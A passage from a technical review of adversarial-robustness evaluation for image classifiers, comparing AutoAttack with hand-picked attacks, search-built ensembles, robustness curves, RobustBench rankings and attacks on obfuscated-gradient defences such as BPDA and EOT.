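The one exception was a CIFAR-10 network by Qin and colleagues, who had reported 52.81%. AutoAttack gave 52.84%, a difference of about three images in 10,000. Their evaluation had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or 36,000 gradient computations for an image that survives. AutoAttack needs about 1,900 for such an image, plus Square Attack's 5,000 queries. A thorough evaluation with ordinary tools could therefore match AutoAttack, but few papers had done one.

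Later defence papers often reported accuracies that AutoAttack could not lower. In Ecosyste.ms' copy of the documentation, seven of the 44 CIFAR-10 models on the L∞ list have identical published and AutoAttack accuracies, probably because their developers had already run AutoAttack. The same list includes a network by Jin and Rinard whose published accuracy of 71.22% fell to 1.35% under AutoAttack.

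### What each attack contributed

The table shows how differently the four attacks can behave on three CIFAR-10 networks. It gives each network's robust accuracy under each attack, run alone on the full test set.

| | Pang and colleagues, not adversarially trained | Xiao and colleagues | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.52% | 79.28% | 87.14% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | 39.99% | 44.75% |
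| APGD, targeted DLR | 0.00% | 32.34% | 44.28% |
| Targeted FAB | 0.00% | 79.28% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 20.44% | 53.10% |
| All four combined | 0.00% | 18.50% | 44.04% |
| Published figure | 31.4% | 52.4% | 47.04% |

On Pang and colleagues' network, where the cross-entropy gradients round to zero, the single run with cross-entropy loss succeeded on only about 4% of the test images. Targeted APGD-DLR and targeted FAB, which use logit differences, each reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

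Xiao and colleagues' defence keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can change which activations survive, so the logits change abruptly and the local gradient predicts them poorly. FAB relies on a linear approximation of the decision boundary and found no adversarial examples. Square Attack, which doesn't depend on smooth logits, was the strongest single attack, but the others found adversarial examples for 194 images that it missed.

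Mądry and colleagues' network has no such weakness. The results of the three gradient attacks are within half a percentage point of one another, and combining the attacks fools only 24 more images.

That small gain is typical. On 41 of the 49 models, the combined accuracy is less than half a point below that of the strongest single attack, and the largest difference is 2.2 points. An evaluator who knew in advance which attack would work best could usually run it alone with little loss. She doesn't know, and the wrong choice can be very costly:

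| Attack | Models on which it alone went below the published accuracy | Models on which it was the strongest single attack | Worst shortfall compared with the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 21 | 0 | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 45 | 33 | under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | 39 | 5 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 | 9 | 70 points, or 89 with the additional models |

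(On the remaining two models, targeted APGD-DLR tied for strongest, once with FAB and once with Square Attack.)

Croce and Hein report a worst shortfall of 70 points for Square Attack, but their appendix contains a larger one. At ε = 0.02, a CIFAR-10 model that Pang and colleagues published in 2019 kept 88.55% accuracy under Square Attack and 0.01% under targeted APGD-DLR. Square Attack's worst shortfall is therefore about as large as the worst for APGD with cross-entropy.

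Targeted APGD-DLR is by far the most reliable of the four attacks. Even in its worst result, on Xiao and colleagues' network, it reduced robust accuracy to 20 points below the published figure. APGD with cross-entropy was not the strongest attack on any of the 49 models, though it may have broken individual images that the others missed.

*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each attack adds when the attacks run in sequence. It used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four networks, three of them robust networks from RobustBench and one with Xiao and colleagues' defence. The table gives the share of images that the attacks had broken by the end of each stage at ε = 8/255, without random starts.

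| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | + APGD, targeted DLR | + targeted FAB | + Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network 1 | 28.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| Robust network 2 | 38.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| Robust network 3 | 40.3% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| Xiao and colleagues' defence | 64.3% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 86.5% |

FAB and Square Attack together broke one additional image on the three robust networks. On the fourth network, Square Attack broke 109 more images. The order of the attacks affects these counts, because an image that both APGD and FAB could break counts only towards APGD, which runs first. The results show that FAB was redundant after APGD on these networks, but they don't show that it was a weak attack. With 1,000 images, the experiment can't reliably detect contributions of a few images in 10,000, such as the 24 on Mądry and colleagues' network.

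### A minimal test

Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimal test for any new defence because, without any tuning, it gave good results on all the models they tested. They don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. The evidence supports their proposal, since the same fixed settings improved on evaluations designed by the defences' own developers for 48 of 49 models.

Xiao and colleagues' network shows why AutoAttack shouldn't be the only test. When Croce and Hein reran Square Attack on it with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, instead of 5,000 queries and one run, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%, compared with 18.50% under the full standard ensemble. Sampling error on 500 images is only about 1.2 points, so AutoAttack had shown that the defence was weak but overestimated its accuracy under attack by roughly ten points.

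RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard evaluation but also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which evaluators design for a particular defence. According to Ecosyste.ms' copy of its documentation, the two are complementary, and the goal is to report the lowest known robust accuracy for each model. Adaptive attacks are especially welcome when AutoAttack's automatic checks indicate that its score may be too high.

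## Choosing the attacks, their cost and what the score can rank

Many evaluators run PGD with restarts, CW-PGD and MIM alongside AutoAttack, which already contains attacks similar to all three. APGD with cross-entropy is a form of PGD with momentum, so it covers much of what PGD and MIM do. Targeted APGD-DLR uses a rescaled version of CW-PGD's margin loss. The hand-picked attacks can therefore lower the combined score only if their settings succeed on images where AutoAttack's fixed settings fail.

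### What the hand-picked attacks add

On an ordinary adversarially trained network, changing only the loss strengthens the attack very little. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, ran 20-step PGD on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with the plain margin between a target class and the correct class. They then repeated the attack with six rescaled versions of that margin, three of which are shown in the table. The counts include images that the network misclassifies without any attack.

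| Loss | Images misclassified | Missed by the plain margin | Found only by the plain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain margin | 5,219 | – | – |
| Difference of softmax probabilities | 5,172 | 4 | 51 |
| Targeted DLR | 5,078 | 2 | 143 |
| Difference of sigmoids | 4,820 | 1 | 400 |

All six rescaled losses together could add at most 20 images to the 5,219, or 0.2 percentage points. These attacks differ by up to four points in strength, but the weaker ones mostly succeed on images where the strongest one also succeeds.

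PGD and CW-PGD, run separately, usually give much higher scores than AutoAttack. Gao and colleagues also trained five CIFAR-10 networks, each against a different attack, and tested them all in the same way. "MM" is their minimum-margin attack, which tries several target classes in turn. The AutoAttack column uses the targeted version, which is now standard.

| Attack used in training | PGD, 20 steps | CW-PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Gap between the lower single score and AutoAttack |
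|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.14% | 49.95% | 46.12% | 3.83 points |
| CW-PGD | 51.47% | 53.26% | 45.26% | 6.21 points |
| MM, 10 fixed steps | 54.96% | 51.18% | 46.39% | 4.79 points |
| MM, 20 fixed steps | 55.24% | 51.16% | 46.73% | 4.43 points |
| MM, 20 adaptive steps | 55.04% | 51.84% | 47.09% | 4.75 points |

The network trained against CW-PGD has the highest accuracy under CW-PGD and the lowest under AutoAttack. An evaluator who took the lower of the two single scores would rank it second of the five, when it should be last. A network can learn to resist the attack it trained on, so that attack is a poor choice for comparing it with other networks.

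Weak settings explain part of the gap. Gao and colleagues report a step size of ε/4, or 2/255, but the first network's scores match those they list elsewhere for a smaller step of 0.003. With 20 steps of 2/255, the same network kept 49.36% accuracy under PGD and 48.48% under CW-PGD, so its gap shrinks from 3.83 points to 2.36.

None of these gaps shows how many images PGD would break that AutoAttack does not. To find out, an evaluator can run the extra attacks on the images that survive AutoAttack. The most useful additions are probably attacks whose settings differ from AutoAttack's, such as PGD with many restarts, PGD with steps of 2ε, or the plain margin loss with one run per target class. Another 20-step run with cross-entropy is unlikely to break any more images.

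### Separate scores as a diagnosis

An attack that breaks no new image leaves the combined score unchanged, but its separate score can still help explain a result. The combined score shows only how many images survived every attack.

| Pattern in the separate scores | Likely explanation | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| CW-PGD far below PGD | cross-entropy gradients lost to rounding | divide the logits or use 64-bit arithmetic |
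| PGD with restarts far below one run | a loss surface on which most runs fail | add restarts until the score stops falling |
| MIM far below PGD | an unsuitable start or step size in PGD | start PGD at the clean image, with larger steps |
| Square Attack below the gradient attacks | masked gradients | design an attack for this defence |
| AutoAttack far below all hand-picked attacks | weak settings, or a defence fitted to those attacks | rerun them with more steps and all target classes |

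For this purpose, the evaluator needs each attack's result on the full set of images, which AutoAttack's cumulative log doesn't give.

### Counting forward and backward passes

A PGD step needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. FAB also classifies each new image, which adds a forward pass per iteration. Square Attack uses only forward passes. The table gives the approximate amount of computation for an image that no attack breaks.

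| Attack | Passes per image |
|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps, 1 run | 40 |
| MIM, 40 steps | 80 |
| CW-PGD, 100 steps, 1 run | 200 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 4,000 |
| AutoAttack: APGD with cross-entropy | 200 |
| AutoAttack: targeted APGD-DLR, 9 runs | 1,800 |
| AutoAttack: targeted FAB, 9 runs | 2,700 |
| AutoAttack: Square Attack | 5,000 |
| **AutoAttack in total** | **9,700** |

Adding MIM and one run of CW-PGD to AutoAttack increases computation by about 3%, while adding 20 runs of PGD increases it by about 41%.

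AutoAttack's average number of passes is lower because it stops attacking an image once one of its attacks succeeds. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured the actual number of passes on 30 networks. The average rose almost in a straight line with robust accuracy, from about 195 passes per image for a network with 0% to 7,566 for one with 77.1%. Extending the line to 100% gives about 9,750, close to the total in the table.

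The number of passes is only a rough guide to running time, because a backward pass takes longer than a forward pass and some attacks do extra work between passes. On a small CIFAR-10 network, Gao and colleagues measured 60 seconds for 20-step PGD and 5,970 seconds for AutoAttack, about 100 times as long. In the worst case, where every attack runs on every image, they put the ratio at 440.

### Cheaper evaluations and what they distort

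Suppose an evaluator drops FAB, cuts APGD from 100 iterations to 40, and uses a random quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images. The first two changes reduce the number of passes for a surviving image from 9,700 to 5,800, of which Square Attack uses 5,000. Using a quarter of the images then reduces the total to 15% of the original. This last change alone would remove 75% of the passes, compared with 40% for the other two combined, and it is the only one that doesn't make the network look more robust on average.

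Using fewer images makes the score less precise. At a robust accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 images, 1.0 with 2,500 and 1.6 with 1,000. Comparing two models on the same images is more precise. If their results differ on 4% of 2,500 images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points, which is small enough to confirm an improvement of two points but not one of half a point.

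Cutting the number of steps biases the score upwards, but a larger step size can reduce the bias. On Gao and colleagues' PGD-trained network, going from 20 steps of 2/255 to 10 raised accuracy under PGD from 49.36% to 50.54%. Doubling the step size to 4/255, still with 10 steps, brought accuracy down to 49.52%, which removed most of the increase. APGD makes a similar adjustment by fitting its step-size schedule to the number of iterations, but with 40 iterations it takes only two or three steps at each of the last few step sizes.

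The effect of dropping an attack depends on the defence. FAB accounts for 28% of AutoAttack's maximum compute, and it broke almost no additional images after APGD in the sequential tests described earlier. Square Attack accounts for more than half the compute and also added almost nothing on the robust networks in those tests, but it broke 109 more images in 1,000 on Xiao and colleagues' defence. To keep this check with less compute, the evaluator can run Square Attack on a random sample of the images that survived APGD. If it breaks none of 300 such images, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it would break fewer than about 1% of all the surviving images.

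Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, keeps Square Attack but drops FAB from the final protocol. The paper's defence replaces a network's last layer with one that compares distances to class averages, and it changes abruptly when an intermediate label flips. Wang therefore runs APGD on smoother stand-ins for the defence and tests the resulting images on the real one. The protocol reports the lowest accuracy under any single attack, which can be higher than the per-example worst-case accuracy.

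Wang also retests the original networks under the same settings, which makes the comparison fairer than one with published AutoAttack scores. Some bias remains, because a weaker attack can overstate one network's robustness more than another's. On ImageNet, Wang reports gains of 1.5 to 2.7 points using 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain them. Small differences in how well the attacks worked could much more easily explain the gains of 0.4 and 0.8 points on two of the CIFAR-100 networks.

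Large surveys need to save even more computation. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025) compares 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities, including robustness. Instead of AutoAttack, it uses PGD and single-step FGSM, and measures robustness as the geometric mean of the accuracies under the two attacks, relative to clean accuracy. The paper reports that AutoAttack leads to very similar conclusions, which supports using this measure to study broad trends.

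However, the score isn't a robust accuracy. If a model has 40% accuracy under FGSM and 10% under PGD, the geometric mean is 20%, although the true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. Dividing by clean accuracy can also reverse the ranking of two models. A model with 80% clean and 20% robust accuracy gets a relative score of 25%, while one with 60% clean and 18% robust accuracy gets 30%.

### Ensembles built by search

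Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's four attacks by hand, but Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automated the choice in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. Their method, AutoAE, starts with an empty ensemble and a pool of candidate attacks, each available with different numbers of steps. In each round, it adds the attack that breaks the most additional images per step.

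Suppose attack A breaks 40 of 100 images in 50 steps and 45 in 100 steps, while attack B breaks 30 in 50 steps. AutoAE first picks A with 50 steps, which breaks 0.8 images per step. Suppose that, of the remaining images, B would break ten in 50 steps and A would break five in 100 steps. AutoAE then adds B, since 0.2 images per step is better than 0.05. If a later round adds the 100-step version of A, AutoAE removes the 50-step version once the search ends, because the longer run makes it redundant.

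Liu and colleagues prove that this greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same pool of attacks and number of steps. The proof relies on the fact that an attack never breaks more new images when it joins a larger ensemble. The guarantee holds for the network and images used in the search, and it is very loose compared with the differences that matter here. If the best possible ensemble broke 50% of the images, the guarantee would only ensure that AutoAE's broke about 32%.

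The results are much better than the guarantee. Liu and colleagues searched for one ensemble per norm, using 5,000 training images and an older CIFAR-10 network for each. They allowed 1,000 steps in total, about half as many as AutoAttack's gradient attacks take on a surviving image. They then applied the two ensembles unchanged to 45 leading defences. The new ensembles matched or beat existing ensembles on all but one defence, and gave a new lowest accuracy on 29.

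Most of these improvements were probably small. On the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 defences under L∞, AutoAE's estimates of robust accuracy were 0.01 to 0.09 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's, a difference of one to nine images in 10,000, and the ranking of the ten networks did not change. This suggests that AutoAttack was already close to the best that gradient attacks of this kind can do on networks that don't mask their gradients. AutoAE's pool did not contain Square Attack or any other gradient-free method, so its ensembles are a weaker safeguard than AutoAttack against masked gradients.

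Gao and colleagues' minimum-margin attack saves computation by using a single strong attack. It maximizes the plain margin z_t − z_y with APGD's adaptive step size, first targeting the wrong class with the highest probability on the clean image. If that fails, it tries the second most likely wrong class, then the third, and stops as soon as one succeeds. MM3 uses three targets and 20 steps, while MM+ uses nine targets and 100 steps.

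| | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | CIFAR-10, large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack: accuracy | 46.12% | 22.53% | 47.36% | 49.82% |
| MM3: accuracy | 46.69% | 22.98% | 49.15% | 50.26% |
| MM+: accuracy | 46.11% | 22.53% | 47.29% | 49.82% |
| AutoAttack: time | 5,970 s | 2,967 s | 25,116 s | 40,178 s |
| MM3: time | 126 s | 91 s | 332 s | 796 s |
| MM+: time | 1,421 s | 746 s | 4,431 s | 10,773 s |

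MM3 takes 1% to 3% of AutoAttack's time. Gao and colleagues call its performance comparable to AutoAttack's. That is fair for three of the networks but too generous for SVHN, where MM3 overstates robust accuracy by 1.8 points. MM+ matches or slightly beats AutoAttack on every network in about a quarter of the time or less.

MM3's choice of targets causes some of its error. On the small CIFAR-10 network, with a fixed step size, trying three targets instead of nine weakened the attack by 0.42 points. The gap fell to 0.11 points when Gao and colleagues ranked the classes after a 20-step PGD attack instead of on the clean image. A single attack of this kind still can't replace AutoAttack on an unfamiliar defence, because every run depends on useful gradients.

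Adaptive Auto Attack, from *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), records which starting directions led to adversarial examples on earlier images and favours them on later ones. It also abandons images that look hard to attack and spends the remaining steps on the others. The paper reports lower accuracy under attack than earlier methods on nearly 50 defences, with about a tenth of the iterations on average. An abandoned image still counts as robust, so the method overestimates robustness if it abandons images that more steps would have broken.

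### From a single ε to the whole curve

AutoAttack, AutoAE and the minimum-margin attack each give robust accuracy at one ε. Scionis and colleagues use minimum-norm attacks, and the sizes of the perturbations these attacks find give an estimate of robust accuracy at every ε. Scionis and colleagues call the plot of robust accuracy against ε the robustness–perturbation curve.

No single attack finds the smallest perturbation for every image. Scionis and colleagues therefore run a pool of attacks and keep the smallest distance for each image. The resulting curve of robust accuracy against ε is the "attack frontier", the lowest curve the pool can produce, and it reflects the per-example worst case at every ε.

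Suppose two attacks give these distances for four images, all of which the model classifies correctly:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Average** | **2.75** | **3.00** | **2.50** |

The area under each curve equals the average distance here, so a stronger attack has a smaller area. The Attack Optimality Index (AOI), which comes from the *AttackBench* comparison, turns these areas into a score:

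AOI = (ρ₀ · ε_min − area for the attack) / (ρ₀ · ε_min − area for the frontier)

ρ₀ is the clean accuracy, and ε_min is the ε at which the frontier reaches zero. With ρ₀ = 1 and ε_min = 4, attack A scores (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5), or 83%, and attack B scores 67%. Together they score 100%. B is weaker overall but supplies the best result for image 3.

Scionis and colleagues then search for the best ensemble within a fixed budget of passes, which they call queries. Like AutoAE, their algorithm is greedy. In each round, it adds an attack or gives more queries to one already in the ensemble, choosing the change that raises the average AOI most per additional query. Each run can use up to 1,000 queries, and the algorithm can also add random restarts or runs aimed at one of the nine most likely wrong classes. The budgets are 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and each larger ensemble extends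 the previous one.

The pool contains seven minimum-norm methods. One is a new version of APGD whose radius shrinks when it finds an adversarial example and grows when it doesn't. Under L∞, the 12,000-query ensemble uses 8,700 queries for random restarts and only 100 for targeted runs. This is almost the opposite of AutoAttack's approach, which replaced restarts with targeted runs. Under L2, restarts and targeted runs get similar shares of the queries.

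### How the new ensembles compare with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues used 30 robust networks and 1,000 images for each. They built the ensembles on 17 of the networks and tested them on the other 13. The table shows the number of those 13 networks on which their ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack. The comparison also covers the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

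| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Usual ε only, 12,000 queries | Average difference in accuracy at the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

The L2 result is the most convincing. Even the smallest ensemble beats AutoAttack on most networks, and the improvement at the usual ε can be large. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 20.3%, while the new ensembles reduced it to 16.8% with 4,000 queries and 15.5% with 12,000.

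Under L∞, the most common setting, AutoAttack still has a slight advantage at the usual ε. The new ensemble tied with it on four networks and beat it on one. The comparison over whole curves looks better for the new ensembles, but it is less direct because AutoAttack doesn't produce distances. Scionis and colleagues instead ran it at ten values of ε and joined the points with straight lines. Most of the AOI differences under L∞ are below half a percentage point, so the error from joining the points could affect some results.

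Which method needs fewer queries depends on the network. AutoAttack averaged about 4,300 queries on the 13 networks under L2 and 5,100 under L∞, in each case for a single ε. The 4,000-query ensemble uses about as many and gives the whole curve, but the 12,000-query version uses more than twice as many. AutoAttack needs far fewer queries on weak networks because it finishes early, and it used only 372 per image on one ImageNet network under L2.

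An evaluator who wants several points on the curve can also run AutoAttack at each of them. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested their defence at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Such a series can take less compute than four full evaluations if the evaluator starts with the smallest ε. A perturbation that succeeds at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255 and 8/255, so at each larger ε she has to attack only the inputs for which no attack has yet succeeded.

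Like AutoAE's pool, Scionis and colleagues' pool contains only gradient-based attacks. They acknowledge that it can't faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients or contain non-differentiable steps.

### Ranking defences across ε

The ranking of two networks can change with ε, because their robust-accuracy curves can cross. Scionis and colleagues recalculated AutoAttack's ranking over a range of ε values. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. Under L∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two.

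These shifts don't mean that the usual rankings are arbitrary. At a very small ε, the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy, so some changes in order are expected as ε grows. The CIFAR-10 networks had also been trained for different norms, and many in the L2 ranking had been trained for L∞. Under L∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks whose order changed only above the usual ε. A ranking at 8/255 is therefore valid for that limit, but it is weak evidence of which network would do best at 2/255.

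The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is a proposed way to rank networks without choosing an ε. It uses the largest distance that any network in the comparison achieves on each image. These distances define the "defence frontier", an imaginary network that is as robust on each image as the most robust real network for that image. A network's DOI is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier.

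Suppose the smallest perturbations for four images are 1, 2, 4 and 5 on network P, and 3, 3, 3 and 1 on network Q. The frontier distances are 3, 3, 4 and 5, which average 3.75. P averages 3.0, for a DOI of 80%, and Q averages 2.5, for a DOI of 67%. At ε = 2.5, however, Q is robust on three images and P on only two. P has the higher DOI because of its large distances on images 3 and 4, but Q is the better choice for a user who cares about perturbations up to 2.5.

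The DOI thus replaces the choice of one ε with a choice of weights. It gives equal weight to equal intervals of ε, including those where the perturbations may be easy to see. The score also depends on which networks are compared, because adding one can raise the frontier and lower the other networks' scores. Scionis and colleagues release a fixed set of reference networks to limit this problem. Their rankings barely changed between 4,000 and 12,000 queries.

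The DOI also shows how much a ranking depends on the norm. A CIFAR-10 network by Gowal and colleagues, trained for L∞, ranks first under that norm but in the bottom half under L0 (which counts the changed values), L1 and L2. A network by Jiang and colleagues, trained for L1, ranks in the top three under L0, L1 and L2 but near the bottom under L∞.

Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to reject a new defence with fewer queries. If its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, further queries can only lower it more. This reasoning is sound if the established defence's curve is taken as fixed, but that curve is also only an upper bound, and a stronger attack could lower it below the new defence's curve.

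### RobustBench and the case for a fixed standard

RobustBench, launched in 2020, ranks published defences by their robust accuracy at fixed L2 and L∞ perturbation limits. To keep the scores comparable, it restricts entries to networks that always give the same output for the same input, have generally non-zero gradients and don't run an optimisation loop when they classify. These rules exclude many of the defences on which AutoAttack would be least reliable. The leaderboard shows the lowest known accuracy next to AutoAttack's figure, so a later, stronger evaluation can correct an entry.

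In January 2022, the leading CIFAR-10 network had 66.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. In June 2026, the strongest existing network in Wang's tests, by Bartoldson and colleagues, had 74.1%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the strongest had 58.5%. The later figures come from Wang's own protocol, so they aren't exact leaderboard scores, but they indicate an improvement of roughly seven points on CIFAR-10 in four years.

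Small differences on the leaderboard mean much less. The fifth and sixth networks in January 2022 had robust accuracies of 62.83% and 62.80%, a difference of three images out of 10,000. Even if they disagreed on only 5% of the test images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.2 points. The order is correct for AutoAttack on those images, but it doesn't show which network would be more robust on new ones.

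In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), Lorenz and colleagues argue that AutoAttack's perturbations at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because simple detectors can spot almost all of them. They also argue that results on small CIFAR-10 images don't carry over well to larger ones. Redgrave and Czajka similarly found that human observers noticed larger perturbations fairly often, though they almost always missed the smallest ones.

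This is a good reason to report smaller values of ε as well. It is a weaker argument against AutoAttack, which isn't designed to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about a detector could look for perturbations that fool both the detector and the classifier, so high detection rates for AutoAttack's images don't show that such an attacker would fail.

The main argument for a fixed standard is that it prevents the people who built a defence from choosing the attack used to test it. A convenient choice can make the worst of five defences appear second best, as the network trained against CW-PGD shows. A common ε and test set also make scores comparable across papers. However, developers may optimise for that one setting. Reporting AutoAttack at the usual ε, along with a curve and extra attacks, keeps scores comparable without relying on that setting alone.

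### How close the score can be to the truth

For one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests, robust accuracy is provably at least 93.32%. AutoAttack gave 93.96%, so it overestimated the true value by at most 0.64 points, or 64 images in 10,000.

This precision isn't possible for the leading CIFAR-10 networks, because current verifiers generally can't prove a useful lower bound for them. The MNIST result was possible because the network's training made it easy to verify, but such training reduces accuracy far more on CIFAR-10, as the SABR network described earlier illustrates.

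A small gap on a verifiable network is also weak evidence about other networks. Training for verification limits how much a network's outputs can vary within the ε-ball, which probably also makes the network easier to attack thoroughly. If a network without such a proof keeps 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, its true robust accuracy could be 73.9% or much lower. The small improvements from AutoAE and MM+ suggest that AutoAttack's error is usually small on adversarially trained networks, but those attacks use much the same gradients and losses as AutoAttack, so they could miss the same adversarial examples.

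## When every attack in the ensemble fails for the same reason

Running several attacks guards against overestimating robustness only if the attacks fail for different reasons. Suppose each of four attacks misses 30% of the images that have an adversarial example within ε. If the failures are independent, all four miss 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, of these images. If all four follow the same useless gradient, they miss the same 30%, and a fifth attack that follows it will miss them too.

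Changing the loss fixes only one kind of useless gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient that an attack follows is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits multiplied by the derivative of the logits with respect to the pixels. With cross-entropy, floating-point rounding can make the first factor zero, and the margin and DLR losses fix this. But suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the logits, so the second factor is zero whichever loss is used. PGD, MIM, CW-PGD, APGD and FAB then have no gradient to follow, and Square Attack is the only one of AutoAttack's four attacks that can still make progress.

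### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from the way a defence works. They distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence contains a step without a usable derivative, such as rounding, or because of numerical instability.
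- Stochastic gradients change from one computation to the next, because the defence makes random choices when it classifies an image. A single gradient describes only one random draw.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients often come from defences that run a network many times in a row, using each output as the next input. Backpropagation then multiplies many derivatives together. Fifty factors of 0.5 give about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of 2 give about 10¹⁵.

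Their remedy for shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to compute the loss, but replaces the broken step with a similar smooth function when she computes the gradient. If the broken step is a preprocessor g that changes the image only slightly, she can use the identity function as the replacement. She then takes the gradient of the classifier f at the preprocessed image:

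∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(x′), with x′ = g(x)

A pixel value of 0.735, for example, rounds to 0.7. The true gradient is zero, but the classifier's gradient at 0.7 may indicate that a higher value would increase the loss. Two steps of 0.01 bring the pixel to 0.755, which rounds to 0.8 and changes the network's input.

BPDA's approximate gradients are slightly wrong, so it often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack. The attacker has to keep the real defence in the forward pass and use the smooth replacement only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the replacement in both passes, the attack was completely ineffective against one defence and many times weaker against another.

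If the gradients are stochastic, the attacker averages them over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). If they vanish or explode, the attacker can write the image as x = h(z), where h is chosen so that the defence g leaves h(z) unchanged, meaning g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then search over z without differentiating through the defence's loop.

### Seven of the nine defences at ICLR 2018

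Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The table gives the accuracy each of the seven kept under attack. The rows are not comparable because the datasets and perturbation limits differ.

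| Defence | Kind of gradient problem | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding of pixel values | shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations such as JPEG compression | shattered, some also random | over 60% | 0% |
| Detection by distance to neighbouring inputs | shattered | – | 5% |
| Randomly dropping neurons | stochastic | – | 0% |
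| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing | – | 55% |

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both use a generative model to move an image closer to the training data before classification. For Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's outputs. A perfect version of the defence would return these images unchanged, so it would have 0% accuracy. The real version searches imperfectly and distorts even these images, and BPDA succeeded on only 45% of them. The remaining 55% therefore reflects the difficulty of attacking the defence's search more than the strength of the idea behind it.

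The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce the accuracy of either below what its paper had claimed. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and the second defence kept 15% at half that limit.

### Averaging gradients on randomised models

An attacker who faces a randomised model wants a perturbation that works for most random draws, so she maximises the expected loss. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

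∇E[L(t(x))] = E[∇L(t(x))]

Here t is the model's random transformation and E is the average over all draws of t. The attacker estimates the right-hand side by averaging over a sample of draws. Signed steps need only the correct sign of each slope. Suppose the true slope for one pixel value is +1, and the slopes from single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 3. One draw then gives the correct sign 63% of the time, the average of 10 draws 85%, and the average of 20 draws 93%. Using 20 draws instead of one takes 20 times as much computation per step.

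When testing randomised models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per APGD step. They also changed Square Attack to keep a patch only if the loss improved on average over 20 forward passes. For each image, they counted the attack that did best on average over five runs, which avoids spurious errors from repeated trials. The table shows five of their nine tests, all on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Model | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Square Attack | Combined |
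|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| En₅RN, an ensemble of five noisy networks | 51.48% | 48.81% | 49.37% | 78.61% | 45.56% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 52.8% | 30.1% | 31.9% | – | 26.3% |
| ME-Net, without it | 40.8% | 21.5% | 24.3% | – | 18.2% |
| JEM-10 | 47.6% | 11.69% | 15.88% | 79.32% | 9.92% |
| JEM-0 | 19.8% | 7.19% | 12.63% | 73.12% | 6.36% |

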